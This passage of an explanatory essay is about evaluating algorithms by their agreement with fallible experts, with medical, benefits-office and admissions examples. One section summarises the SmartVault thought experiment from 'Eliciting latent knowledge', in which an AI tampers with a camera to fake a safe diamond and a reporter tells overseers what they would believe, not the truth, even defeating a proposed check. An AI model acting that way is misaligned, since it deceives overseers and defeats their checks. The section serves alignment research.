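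| Simple formula: add three scores and subtract two | 0.44 |
| Most accurate model of a psychologist | 0.43 |
| Most accurate psychologist | 0.39 |
| Average rating of all 29 psychologists | 0.35 |
| Model of that average | 0.33 |
| Typical model of a psychologist | 0.31 |
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 |

The typical improvement was small, from 0.28 to 0.31, and none of the accuracies in the table were high. But scoring the models by their agreement with the psychologists would have hidden the improvement, since the correlation between a typical psychologist's ratings and their own model's predictions was only 0.77.

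### The lens model equation

Goldberg explained the result with the lens model, which treats a judge as someone who sees the world through a set of imperfect cues, here the 11 test scores. It divides the judge's accuracy into two parts:

r = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

The terms are as follows, with Goldberg's averages for the 29 psychologists in brackets.

- **r** is the correlation between the judge's ratings and the true diagnoses (0.28).
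- **Rₑ** is how well the best linear formula predicts the diagnoses from the cues (0.46). It describes the task and is the same for every judge.
- **Rₛ** is how well a linear formula predicts the judge's own ratings from the cues (0.77).
- **G** is the correlation between the predictions of those two formulas (0.68). It is high if the judge gives each cue about the weight it deserves.
- **C** is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained (0.08). It is above zero if the judge has some valid insight that a weighted sum of the cues cannot express.

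The first part of the equation is the accuracy a judge gets from weighing the cues sensibly. Multiplying by Rₛ reduces it, because a judge who applies the weights inconsistently loses some of that accuracy. The second part is the accuracy that comes from anything more subtle than weighing the cues.

A model of the judge always applies its weights in the same way, so its Rₛ is 1. This makes the second part of the equation zero and leaves G × Rₑ, which is 0.68 × 0.46 = 0.31. If we subtract the judge's accuracy from the model's, we get

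advantage of the model = G × Rₑ × (1 − Rₛ) − C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

With the averages above, the model gains 0.07 by being consistent and loses 0.05 by dropping the psychologist's subtler insights, a net gain of just under 0.03. The psychologists noticed something real that the formula missed, but their inconsistency lowered their accuracy by more than those insights raised it.

The same equation explains why a model of the psychologists' average rating was no better than the average itself. Averaging 29 people had cancelled out most of the noise, raising Rₛ to 0.89, so the model could remove little more and still lost the subtler insights. The average also beat the typical individual model (0.35 versus 0.31), because averaging reduces both random slips and each person's odd habits, while a formula fitted to one person removes only the slips.

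Kahneman and Klein consider noise the only plausible explanation of Goldberg's result. But noise may not fully explain it, because Goldberg reports no repeat ratings of the same profiles and so could not measure the psychologists' inconsistency directly. Clinicians at the time believed that psychosis appeared in complicated combinations of scores. If some of them consistently applied complicated rules that were wrong, a linear model would have dropped those rules along with the random errors. Either way, the model did better than the psychologist, and Kahneman and Klein cite a 2008 meta-analysis by Karelaia and Hogarth that found strong support for the effect.

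A more serious weakness is that the "true" diagnoses were judgements by hospital staff. Goldberg marks only three of the seven samples as uncontaminated, presumably because staff diagnosing patients in the other four could see the test profiles. Results in the three uncontaminated samples were mixed. The typical model beat the typical psychologist by 0.10 in a sample of 42 patients and by 0.02 in one of 77, but in the largest, with 181 patients, the typical psychologist beat the model by 0.07. Goldberg's study shows how a model can outperform the person it imitates, but it is weaker evidence of how often this happens.

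### When expertise deserves trust

Clinical psychologists predicting behaviour may be an unusually easy group to beat. Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors of judgement, while Gary Klein studied the successes of people such as firefighters. They wrote their joint paper expecting to disagree, and found that they mostly agreed about when an expert's intuition is reliable. Two conditions have to hold:

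1. The environment must be regular enough to contain valid cues. A building usually shows signs that it is about to collapse, but public information contains little that would predict the price of a particular share.
2. The expert must have had enough opportunity to learn those cues, through long practice and good feedback.

Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. A study from Klein's side of the field described nurses who could detect life-threatening infections in babies before the blood tests came back positive. At first they could not explain how. Interviews about particular cases uncovered the cues they used. Some had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. An algorithm trained on the medical knowledge of the time would have disagreed with these nurses, and the nurses would often have been right.

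Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who was good at predicting which patients on his ward would develop typhoid. He felt their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he was infecting the people whose illness he predicted. His predictions would have scored well against the record of who later developed typhoid.

The conditions apply to individual tasks rather than whole professions. Auditors may be expert at checking accounts receivable but much worse at spotting signs of fraud, and physicians are good at some diagnoses and poor at others. An expert's confidence is little help in identifying the tasks they do well, because people can feel equally sure of an intuition with or without the relevant skill.

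By this test, the caseworkers in the benefits office are in a poor position. If they flag a claim, they may not hear what an investigator found until months later, if at all. If they pass an invalid claim, probably nobody will tell them. Years of experience under these conditions could make them more confident and their decisions more uniform without making those decisions more accurate.

Even where experts are skilled, an algorithm may be better, because a statistical model can also learn the regularities that experts learn from. Kahneman and Klein point out that their fields judge professionals by different standards. Klein's colleagues compare them with the best people in the same job, while Kahneman's compare them with the best possible use of the available information. An experienced clinician can easily outperform a novice and still be less accurate than a linear formula.

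### Information that the algorithm lacks

The best reason to side with an expert against an algorithm is that the expert has seen something that is not in the data. In Meehl's classic example, a formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but an observer knows that the professor has just broken a leg, so the observer should overrule the formula.

Experts seem to make too many exceptions when they use a formula. Dawes, Faust and Meehl describe studies in which clinicians saw a formula's answer and could override it. They usually did worse than if they had followed it every time, because most of their exceptions were mistaken. In Meehl's original review, extra information did not make clinicians more accurate than the formulas either. Grove and colleagues found that clinicians lagged even further behind the formulas when they had interviewed the person.

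These averages do not show what happens when the extra information is decisive, as a broken leg is. They also come from tasks where the formula had the main predictors. If a benefits program uses only the claim form, a caseworker who has also read a letter from the claimant's doctor will be right about many of the claims on which they disagree.

Evaluators can unintentionally hide the advantage experts get from information the algorithm lacks. For example, the developers of the mammography tool that Lebovitz and colleagues studied gave the experts only the algorithm's inputs. That makes the comparison fair to the algorithm but understates how well the experts do at work. Goldberg's psychologists were limited in the same way, since they never met the patients.

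### MAI-DxO

The Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), a recent system, disagrees with doctors very often and is usually right when it does. It works through a case step by step, choosing which questions to ask and which tests to order before it makes a diagnosis. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version, in which a single language model plays a panel of five doctors. For example, one keeps a ranked list of possible diagnoses, and another argues against the leading diagnosis.

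Microsoft's researchers published the main results for their AI diagnostic system in *Science* in October 2026. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) reports that the system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on more than 300 highly unusual cases. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the detailed figures.

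| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, physicians with reference works | 83% | 36% |
| The same, physicians without reference works | 83% | 22% |
| More typical emergency department cases | 80% | 47% |

The comparison is informative because the reference standard was the known diagnosis for each case. If the figures of 83% and 36% hold for the same cases, the physicians were wrong on 64% of them and the system on 17%. Even if the physicians were also wrong on every case the system got wrong, that leaves 64 − 17 = 47% of cases in which the system was right and the physicians were wrong. An evaluator who had only the physicians' answers and scored the system by agreement would count all of these as its errors, though they are at least 47/83, or 57%, of its correct answers. The system's agreement rate could not exceed 53%. For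 the emergency cases, the same calculation gives at least 33% of cases and 41% of the system's correct answers.

The condition about the same cases matters. In the 2025 study, the system attempted all 304 journal cases, but the physicians attempted only the 56 most recent. (The AI systems tended to do better on those 56 than on the full set, so this did not flatter them.)

In the simulation described by Nori and colleagues, a doctor or an AI system starts with a two- or three-sentence summary of the patient. The doctor or AI then sends questions and test orders to a separate language model, the gatekeeper, which has the full case file. If the real patient never had a test that is ordered, the gatekeeper generates a plausible result. Physicians reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's replies and flagged eight as potentially problematic, but concluded that none of them gave away the diagnosis.

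Another language model grades whether the final answer matches the published diagnosis closely enough that treatment would stay largely the same. The measurement therefore still relies a little on expert agreement, because the researchers checked the model's grades against physicians' grades. The kappa between the two sets of grades was 0.70 for the system's answers and 0.87 for the physicians' answers. The grades differed on five of 112 diagnoses, and in four of those the model graded too strictly, so grading errors cannot account for a gap of 47 points.

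The 21 physicians in the 2025 study were accurate in 20% of cases, which could partly reflect who was chosen and the conditions they worked under. All were generalists, who would normally refer such patients to a specialist. They could not use search engines or consult colleagues, and they spent about 12 minutes on each case. In the *Science* study, access to reference works raised physicians' accuracy from 22% to 36%, which suggests that working conditions matter a good deal. Microsoft has not compared the system with teams of specialists.

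The journal cases are also unrepresentative of ordinary medicine. Editors choose them because they are difficult and instructive, and none of the patients turns out to be healthy or to have a harmless condition, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often the system would diagnose a serious disease in someone who does not have one. The emergency cases in the newer study are closer to ordinary practice. Physicians did better on those, and the gap narrowed to 33 points. Neither set of cases shows whether patients would fare better if the system were used.

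Other researchers have found a smaller gap in the same direction. In an April 2026 study in *Science* by Brodeur and colleagues, a language model identified the correct diagnosis in 67.1% of cases, compared with 50.0–55.3% for physicians, according to the medical reference service epocrates. The gap was widest when the least information was available, as in early triage. The study tested only reasoning from text, so it left out what a doctor learns by looking at the patient.

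Microsoft plans a study of real patients interacting with MAI-DxO at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. EconoTimes reports that researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent evaluations. The study will again measure only agreement unless the researchers also follow the patients until the diagnosis is clear.

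## What if the algorithm and the experts make the same mistakes?

When MAI-DxO and the physicians gave different diagnoses, the known diagnosis showed who was right. Evaluators who don't have the correct answers and re-examine only the disagreements will miss shared errors, where the algorithm and the experts err in the same direction on the same case. If a claimant is hiding a second income and both the caseworker and the program pass the claim, the mistake raises the agreement rate as much as a correct decision would.

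### How an algorithm comes to share the experts' errors

An algorithm can pick up experts' mistakes most directly through training. A developer who trains a program on caseworkers' past decisions rewards it for reproducing all of them, including the wrong ones. The program mostly doesn't learn the caseworkers' random errors, as was probably true of Goldberg's models of psychologists, but it does learn their habitual ones. If caseworkers wrongly pass self-employed claimants whenever the accounts look tidy, the program can learn that pattern and apply it more consistently than they do.

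Even a program that was not trained on caseworkers' decisions can make the same mistakes as caseworkers if it relies on the same incomplete evidence. If a claim form has no question about savings, neither the caseworker nor the program can detect undeclared savings from it.

The algorithm and the experts may also follow the same mistaken convention. Suppose the office's guidance says that adults who live with their parents have no housing costs, although many of them pay rent. Caseworkers who follow the guidance will refuse some honest claims, and so will a program based on it. Caseworkers in another office with the same guidance would judge those refusals correct.

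(Experts who see the algorithm's answer before they decide may copy its mistakes as well. Hiding the answer prevents that, but it does nothing about the errors described here.)

### Why more experts or more cases do not reveal it

Suppose 40 of the benefits office's 1,000 claims are invalid because of savings that the form does not ask about. The program and every caseworker approve all 40. On the other 960 claims, the program and each caseworker are right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. The program is therefore right on 864 of the 1,000 claims, or 86.4%. The office doesn't know the program's accuracy, so it compares the program with the majority vote of a panel.

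| Caseworkers on the panel | Panel's accuracy | Program's agreement with the panel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.4% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 93.3% | 88.2% |
| 11 | 96.0% | 90.4% |

With a single caseworker, the agreement rate is below the program's true accuracy, because some of the disagreements are the caseworker's slips. In a larger panel, other caseworkers outvote whoever slips, so the agreement rate rises above the true accuracy and levels off at 90.4%, however many people join. The extra four points come from the 40 claims that the program and every caseworker get wrong. The panel is unanimous on those claims, so an office that sends only split votes for further checks will never look at them.

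A larger test set makes the office more confident in the wrong accuracy figure. With 1,000 claims, the 95% margin of error around 90.4% is about 1.8 percentage points either way, and with 100,000 it is about 0.2 points. The true accuracy of 86.4% is outside both ranges.

Errors are easier to notice when the algorithm and the experts don't share them. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (Pavlou, Kurtz and Song, 2021) describes a study that compared chest CT scans for COVID-19 with PCR tests. The scans appeared to clear only 25% of uninfected people. The researchers acknowledged that this figure may be too low, because PCR misses some early infections, and any that the scans caught would have counted as false alarms. The two tests examined different evidence, so PCR's mistakes appeared as disagreements that someone could investigate. If the scans had missed the same infections, those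 mistakes would have counted as agreement.

### St George's Hospital Medical School

In the 1970s, St George's in London received 2,000 or more applications a year and rejected about three quarters of them on the written form alone. About 70% of the applicants it interviewed got an offer, so the first screening largely decided who trained as a doctor there. Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean and one of the assessors, studied how he and his colleagues screened the forms and wrote a program to mimic them, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*. He wanted to save time and hoped the program would treat applicants more consistently.

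In 1979 the program and the human assessors graded the same applicants. *A Blot on the Profession*, a *British Medical Journal* editorial (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), reports that Franglen had modified the program until its results had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's gradings. IEEE Spectrum describes the same figure as the share of cases in which the two agreed. These are different statistics, and it is unclear from the accounts which one Franglen calculated, but either would be a very good result. The school's administrators took the figure as proof that the program could replace the selectors, and by 1982 the program was doing all the initial selection.

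The application form did not record race, so the program inferred it from the applicant's surname and place of birth. IEEE Spectrum reports that a non-European name could bring a penalty of 15 points, and that women received an average penalty of three. In November 1986 Joe Collier, a senior lecturer, happened to pass an office where an administrator, William Evans, was entering applications. Collier (2020), in *a racist episode a necessary reminder*, recalls asking Evans to enter one applicant as a white man and then to change only the sex and ethnicity. Higher scores were worse, and the applicant scored 19 as "male/Caucasian" and 37 as "female/non Caucasian". Evans told him that the white man would get an interview and that the program would reject the woman. The difference of 18 points equals the sum of the two penalties.

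Collier and a colleague, the psychiatrist Aggrey Burke, wrote to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that then investigated breaches of the Race Relations Act. In February 1988 the commission found the school guilty of discrimination. Lowry and Macpherson write that the school may have refused interviews to as many as 60 of its 2,000 applicants each year purely because of their sex or racial origin. The school tried to trace the people affected and offered places to three applicants it had turned down.

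The 1979 comparison could not have detected any of this, because the panel discriminated too. Lowry and Macpherson wrote that the program was "merely reflecting" bias already in the system. Franglen was adjusting the program to match the panel, and a version without the penalties would presumably have matched it less well, so his test favoured including them, which is worse than failing to detect them. The program was also consistent, as he had hoped. Individual assessors may have differed in how far they marked down women and people with foreign names, but the program penalised all of them.

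Selectors from other schools might not have objected either. St George's had a better record than most London medical schools. Students with non-European-sounding names made up 12% of its student body, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School. According to Collier, a senior committee at St George's reviewed the program before the school formally adopted it and saw nothing wrong. Evans raised concerns in 1984, and his manager told him to keep them confidential. When a later internal review questioned the rules about names and birthplaces, Franglen replied that they came from data on previous admissions and would make little difference, although those data were the source of the error.

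Collier's test worked because it did not use the panel's decisions. He needed to know only that an applicant's score should not depend on race or sex, not what the score should have been. Such a test is easy to run and convincing, but it finds only the errors that someone thinks to look for. It also requires a system that anyone can run twice on the same case. A human assessor could not have reread a form with a different name on it as though for the first time. IEEE Spectrum suggests that St George's was caught only because it had written its prejudices into a program.

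### Dental X-rays

The St George's selectors could have judged applicants fairly from the forms they had, but in medical imaging the evidence may be inadequate. Apical periodontitis, for example, is an inflammation around the tip of a tooth's root that destroys the surrounding bone, and dentists look for the resulting dark patch on an X-ray. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026) examined 44 studies of AI systems that detect the condition and recorded the reference standard each study used.

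| Reference standard | Studies |
|---|---|
| A person's reading of the same image | 33 |
| Not possible to determine | 1 |
| A three-dimensional scan, used to check an ordinary X-ray | 5 |
| Tissue under a microscope | 1 |
| Result of treatment years later | 2 |
| A mixture of the image and other information | 2 |

The three-dimensional scan is cone-beam computed tomography (CBCT). In one series of 67 teeth from human cadavers, experts found 27% of the diseased roots confirmed by tissue examination when they read a single digital X-ray, and 89% when they used CBCT. Ordinary X-rays did better in other comparisons, showing 55% of the lesions visible on CBCT in a large series of living patients and 61% in a synthesis of eight studies. Estimates of how much an X-ray misses vary widely, but even the lowest is more than a third of the disease.

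A second reader will miss many of the same lesions, because whether a lesion shows on an X-ray depends on its size and position. In a simulation, lesions confined to the spongy inner bone were invisible if they were smaller than 1 mm at the incisors or 3 mm at the molars. Experts also disagree about X-rays, and two specialists who read 1,717 of them differed on 22% of teeth. But Alkhattab and Bokhary point out that better agreement would not solve the problem, since two people can agree perfectly about an image that does not show the disease.

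They work through what this could mean for a reported result. Suppose a program finds 90% of the lesions that dentists marked on the X-rays and raises a false alarm on 2% of the teeth that they considered healthy. Suppose also that the dentists see only 27% of real lesions, and that the program can tell a diseased tooth from a healthy one only by the signs that dentists use. Of 100 real lesions:

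1. The dentists mark 27, and the program finds 90% of those, or 24.3.
2. The dentists miss 73, and the program flags 2% of those by accident, or about 1.5.
3. In total the program finds about 26.

A study that used the dentists' readings as its reference would report a sensitivity of 90%, even though the program finds 26% of the disease. Alkhattab and Bokhary present this as a scenario, not a correction to published figures. A real program might detect signs that dentists overlook. In one study, measurements of image texture distinguished some lesions that readers could see on CBCT but not on the X-ray. But a program trained on dentists' labels is not rewarded for using such signs, and testing it on dentists' labels cannot show whether it does.

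One commercial family of programs has been tested against both kinds of reference. It found 92.3% of the lesions that two readers had marked on the same X-rays, but only 47.9% of those that two specialists found on CBCT without seeing the program's results. The first study covered just 60 teeth and the second 339, and they differed in other ways too, so the reference standard may not account for the whole gap. Clinicians in the second study found 65.3% of the lesions, so the program must have missed some that people could see, and shared error cannot account for all of its misses.

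Better images do not help if the labels come from those same images. Eleven of the 44 studies tested programs that read CBCT scans, and none of the eleven had a reference independent of the scan. Hiding the programs' output from the dentists would not help either, because the review found no study in which the output had influenced the labels. Alkhattab and Bokhary did not search the literature exhaustively, so their counts may not hold for the whole field.

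### Two studies of knee X-rays

Radiologists grade osteoarthritis of the knee from 0 to 4 on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale. Grade 2 and above counts as disease, and grade 1 is doubtful. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026) tested whether conclusions about an AI assistant depend on who did the grading. In the study, 51 Hungarian high-school students judged 50 knee X-rays from a public archive, once with an AI assistant and once without, four weeks apart. The assistant was a deliberately mediocre classifier trained on other X-rays and grades from the same archive. It matched the archive's labels on 35 of the 50 images.

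The researchers then had one radiologist and two trainee radiologists grade the images again without seeing the archive's labels. After discussion, this panel graded 23 of the 50 images as indeterminate (grade 1). The researchers scored the students' decisions against both sets of labels. The last column shows how often a gain at least this large would occur by chance if the assistant made no difference.

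| Scored against | Accuracy without AI | Accuracy with AI | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archive labels, all 50 images | 60.4% | 65.3% | 0.002 |
| New panel, 27 determinate images | 78.4% | 80.8% | 0.178 |

It is tempting to conclude that the assistant had learned the archive's mistakes and was passing them on to the students. Baltay and colleagues set out with roughly this suspicion, but their data do not support it. The panel departed from the archive's label on 28 images, and on those the assistant sided with the archive 61% of the time. On the other 22 it matched the archive 82% of the time. If it had inherited the archive's errors, one would expect it to side with the archive more often on the disputed images. (The researchers had chosen the images to include a fixed number of the assistant's errors, so this is weak evidence about how such classifiers usually behave.)

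The gain shrank mostly because the researchers left out the indeterminate images. On the 27 that remained, the gain was not significant by the archive's labels either. Measured against those labels, seeing the assistant's answer raised the students' accuracy by 7.7 points on the 23 indeterminate images and by 2.5 points on the rest. The assistant was moving students towards the archive's answer on images where the panel thought there was no clear answer. When the researchers kept all 50 images and counted the indeterminate ones as all healthy or all diseased, the gain was again not significant.

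The new panel is not a much better guide to the truth. Before their discussion, its members agreed little, with a kappa of only 0.181 on the five grades and 0.381 on whether disease was present. Their grades were also higher on average than the archive's, which could reflect a difference in strictness rather than a correction. Calling all 27 determinate images diseased would have scored 77.8%, almost as much as the unaided students. Two other statistical tests found a small gain on those images, so the assistant may have helped a little. Baltay and colleagues claim only that their conclusions were unstable across two expert reference standards.

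A third group of radiologists would not settle the matter if the grading scale leaves something out. *Machine learning for healthcare that matters* recommends that, where possible, developers predict objective outcomes or what patients report, rather than clinicians' assessments alone. It gives the example of a 2021 study by Pierson and colleagues, who used the same archive of knee X-rays.

Pierson and colleagues wanted to explain why Black patients report much more knee pain than other patients whose X-rays have the same grade. The cause could be outside the knee, such as stress. It could also be damage in the knee that the grades miss, since researchers developed the scale decades ago in white British populations. An algorithm that matched radiologists' grades could not help decide between these explanations, because it would reproduce any omission in the scale.

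They therefore trained a neural network on 25,049 X-rays, mainly to predict each patient's own pain score, and tested it on 11,320 X-rays of other patients. In the test group, the average gap in pain between Black and other patients was 10.6 points on a 100-point scale. Adjusting for the radiologists' grades reduced the gap by 9%, to 9.7 points, while adjusting for the network's score reduced it by 43%, to 6.1 points. The X-rays evidently contained information about pain that the grades missed, and that information mattered more for Black patients.

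The network might have recognised a patient's race from the X-ray and predicted more pain on that basis. The researchers checked this and found that the network also predicted pain better than the grades did among patients of the same race. When they removed all Black patients from the training set, the network still accounted for 2.3 times as much of the gap as the grades did, compared with 4.9 times when it was trained on sets of equal size that included them.

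Pain is an imperfect reference too, because it depends on much besides the knee. The network explained only 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grades, and the researchers could not say which features of the image it was using. *Machine learning for healthcare that matters* overstates the result when it says that the model "eliminated" racial disparities in X-ray assessment, since more than half of the gap in pain remained. But checking against pain revealed that the grades left something out, and radiologists could have gone on agreeing with each other indefinitely without noticing. The omission could also affect treatment. In a simulation that selected patients for knee replacement by severe pain and X-ray severity, replacing the grades with the network's score doubled the share of Black patients' knees that were potentially eligible, from 11% to 22%. Nobody has tested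 whether those patients would benefit from the operation.

### Reporting the truth or predicting the expert

Pierson and colleagues could ask patients how much their knees hurt. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, consider AI systems whose actions are too complicated for people to check. Their example is an imaginary building called the SmartVault, in which an AI system protects a diamond:

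1. A model predicts what the security camera will show after any given sequence of actions.
2. The system searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people.
3. Some of those actions might tamper with the camera, so that the video shows a diamond that is no longer there.
4. To predict that video correctly, the model must in some sense represent the tampering. The researchers would like to train an additional part, the reporter, to answer questions from what the model represents, such as whether the diamond is still in place.

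People can supply training answers only for situations they understand. *Eliciting latent knowledge* describes two reporters that this training might produce. One, the direct translator, translates what the model represents into an honest answer. The other, the human simulator, works out what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer.

| Situation | Is the diamond there? | Direct translator | Human simulator | Person's label |
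|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing has happened | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | No | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it and fakes the video | No | No | Yes | Yes |

In the first two situations people are right, so the two reporters get the same score. The blog Astral Codex Ten explains that if the labels contain no mistakes, training doesn't favour telling the truth over telling people what they already believe. Adding cases like the third makes matters worse, because the person's label is wrong and the human simulator matches it. The simulator then scores higher on agreement than the direct translator, just as an exact copy of a fallible expert scores higher than a perfect algorithm. To favour the direct translator, an evaluator needs cases in which people would be wrong and the right answer is known from another source. CBCT provides such cases for dental X-rays,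 but in the SmartVault people may have only the camera.

More cameras or in-person inspections of the vault might help. Christiano and colleagues think these precautions are sensible but do not want to rely on them, because a sufficiently capable system might find actions that deceive all the observers at once. A panel of experts can also be wrong together, but here the system's search for good-looking results could itself create the situations in which everyone is wrong.

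The argument shows that training on people's answers could produce a human simulator, not that it usually will. Christiano and colleagues want methods that work in the worst case, so they reject a method if they find a plausible counterexample. They initially find it plausible that a reporter trained on easy questions would answer harder ones honestly, since the model already represents what is happening and the reporter may only have to translate it. But translation could be difficult if the model represents the world very differently from the way people do. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses cases in which the human simulator is much simpler and faster than the direct translator, which could make training more likely to produce the simulator.

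One proposed remedy was to reward reporters whose answers change when the model's internal state changes, on the assumption that a human simulator would ignore that state. The centre replied that a human simulator could use the state as a source of random numbers for choosing among the things a person might believe after watching the video. Its answers would vary with the state without reporting what the model represents.

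## What if the experts have seen the algorithm's answer?

Once a benefits office puts a program into service, its caseworkers see the program's recommendation when they open a file, with one button to accept it and another to override it. The share of recommendations they accept is easy to collect, but it doesn't measure how often they would have reached the same decision independently. Caseworkers who see a recommendation first judge whether it is wrong enough to change, rather than working out from scratch what should happen to the claim.

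Suppose that caseworkers deciding on their own would agree with the program on 70% of claims. They now see its answer first and give way in half of the disagreements. Half of the remaining 30% is 15%, so measured agreement rises to 85%, although the program is exactly the same. If A is the independent agreement rate and g is the share of disagreements in which the experts give way, then

measured agreement = A + g(1 − A)

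An office that records only final decisions knows the left-hand side and neither of the terms on the right. A figure of 85% could mean that caseworkers independently agree with the program 85% of the time and never give way. It could also mean that they agree 40% of the time and give way in three quarters of the disagreements. (The formula assumes that nobody moves away from the program's answer after seeing it.)

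Caseworkers can make the final decisions better or worse by deferring to the program. Suppose the caseworkers would be right on 80% of claims by themselves, the program is right on 70%, and the two agree on 70% when they decide independently. The agreement identity then implies that the program alone is right on 10% of claims and the caseworker alone on 20%.

| When caseworkers give way | Measured agreement | Final decisions that are correct |
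|---|---|---|
| Never | 70% | 80% |
| Only when the program is right | 80% | 90% |
| In half of disagreements, at random | 85% | 75% |
| In half of disagreements, choosing as well as possible | 85% | 85% |
| In half of disagreements, choosing as badly as possible | 85% | 65% |
| Always | 100% | 70% |

The agreement rate is lower for the best decisions than for the worst, so an office that rewarded staff for high acceptance would push them towards the bottom row.

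### Incorporation bias

The problem gets worse if an evaluator uses the reviewed decisions to measure the program's accuracy. In the random case above, the program would score 85% although it is right on only 70% of claims. Statisticians who study medical tests call this incorporation bias, because the result under test has become part of the reference standard. Stahlmann, Reitsma and Zapf (2023), in *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, explain that a panel deciding who has a disease may use all other information but must not know the result of the test being evaluated, because the study may then overestimate the test's accuracy.

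Archived decisions can have the same problem. Once an office introduces a program, the judgements in its files may no longer be independent of that program. A developer who tests the next version against those judgements is partly comparing the program with its own earlier output. To avoid this, the developer needs to know when staff began to see recommendations, and ideally which ones they saw.

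### Automation bias

Incorporation bias matters mainly because experts may defer to the algorithm even when it is wrong. The tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking is called automation bias, and researchers can measure it by planting wrong suggestions.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with the help of what they believed was an AI system. The radiologists assigned each mammogram a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting how suspicious a mammogram looks. The system's suggested category was correct for all of the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but wrong for 12 of the other 40.

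| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was correct | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong on more than half of the mammograms with a bad suggestion. Every reading came with a suggestion, so the table does not show how the radiologists would have done unaided. Some of the 12 mammograms may have been hard to read anyway.

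The effect would probably not be the same size in ordinary practice. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, Sánchez (2026) notes that the experiment's system, which was wrong in 12 of 40 cases, was far worse than those in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the readings. Sánchez treats the experiment as evidence that radiologists are susceptible to bad advice, but not as an estimate of how often they follow it at work.

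In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at 20 brain scans both with and without AI annotations. When the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 23.3% of readings, down from 63.3% without the AI. The share fell from 60.0% to 46.7% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3% for very experienced readers. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings, so this is weak evidence that the AI's mistakes don't influence very experienced readers, especially since they did in the mammogram study.

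An algorithm can also mislead experts by failing to flag something. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases that the researchers had selected to include many AI errors. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it. When the AI helps cause a reader to miss a cancer, the error would be especially hard for an evaluator to notice, because the reader and the AI agree that nothing is wrong.

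Knowing about AI does not seem to be enough to protect physicians from wrong advice. Sánchez also reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Those who received advice with deliberate errors reasoned less accurately than those who received the advice unaltered. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course reduced the effect. In another experiment, physicians did about equally badly when told that the same wrong advice came from a human expert, so the problem may lie in how people take advice generally.

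Seeing the algorithm's answer may influence one of an expert's decisions and not another. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with radiology residents, wrong AI estimates did not significantly reduce the accuracy of the residents' BI-RADS categories, but they did reduce the accuracy of their recommendations for managing the patient. In 19.4% of the cases where residents chose the right category despite a wrong estimate, they changed their recommendation to follow the AI. An evaluator who recorded only the categories would have concluded that the AI had little influence on the residents.

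### Breast-cancer labels made with and without suggestions

Labels made with an algorithm's help might agree more closely with algorithms in general. Olayinka (2026), in *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement*, examined this with NuCLS, a collection of breast-cancer images in which the same pathologists marked cell nuclei without help and later with an algorithm's suggestions. Olayinka compared the marks of five pathologists at 1,144 locations with the output of HoVer-Net, a program that had not produced the suggestions.

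The pathologists agreed with HoVer-Net 54.7% of the time in both conditions, but many individual judgements changed between conditions. The table covers the 5,188 combinations of pathologist and location with data for both conditions.

| Agreement with HoVer-Net | Share of combinations |
|---|---|
| In both conditions | 44.8% |
| In neither condition | 35.5% |
| Only with suggestions | 9.9% |
| Only without suggestions | 9.7% |

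Almost a fifth of the judgements moved into or out of agreement, but the changes in each direction cancelled out. An evaluator who compared only the averages would have concluded that the way the pathologists produced their labels made no difference.

The study cannot show how much of this movement the suggestions caused. Pathologists contradict themselves when they look at the same material twice, so some judgements would have changed anyway. The unaided condition also came first, so practice could explain some of the change. And because HoVer-Net did not make the suggestions, the result provides little evidence about incorporation bias. Detecting that bias would require measuring agreement with the algorithm that did make them.

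Olayinka also tried different statistical assumptions, such as how far the same nuclei tend to be hard for both the pathologists and HoVer-Net to detect. The difference between the conditions stayed close to zero in many of these analyses, but the estimated agreement rate ranged from about 41% to 65%. Because the slides came from only five patients, Olayinka does not claim that the two conditions are equivalent. The practical recommendation is to report who made the labels and how, along with the agreement figure.

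### Low override rates as evidence of quality

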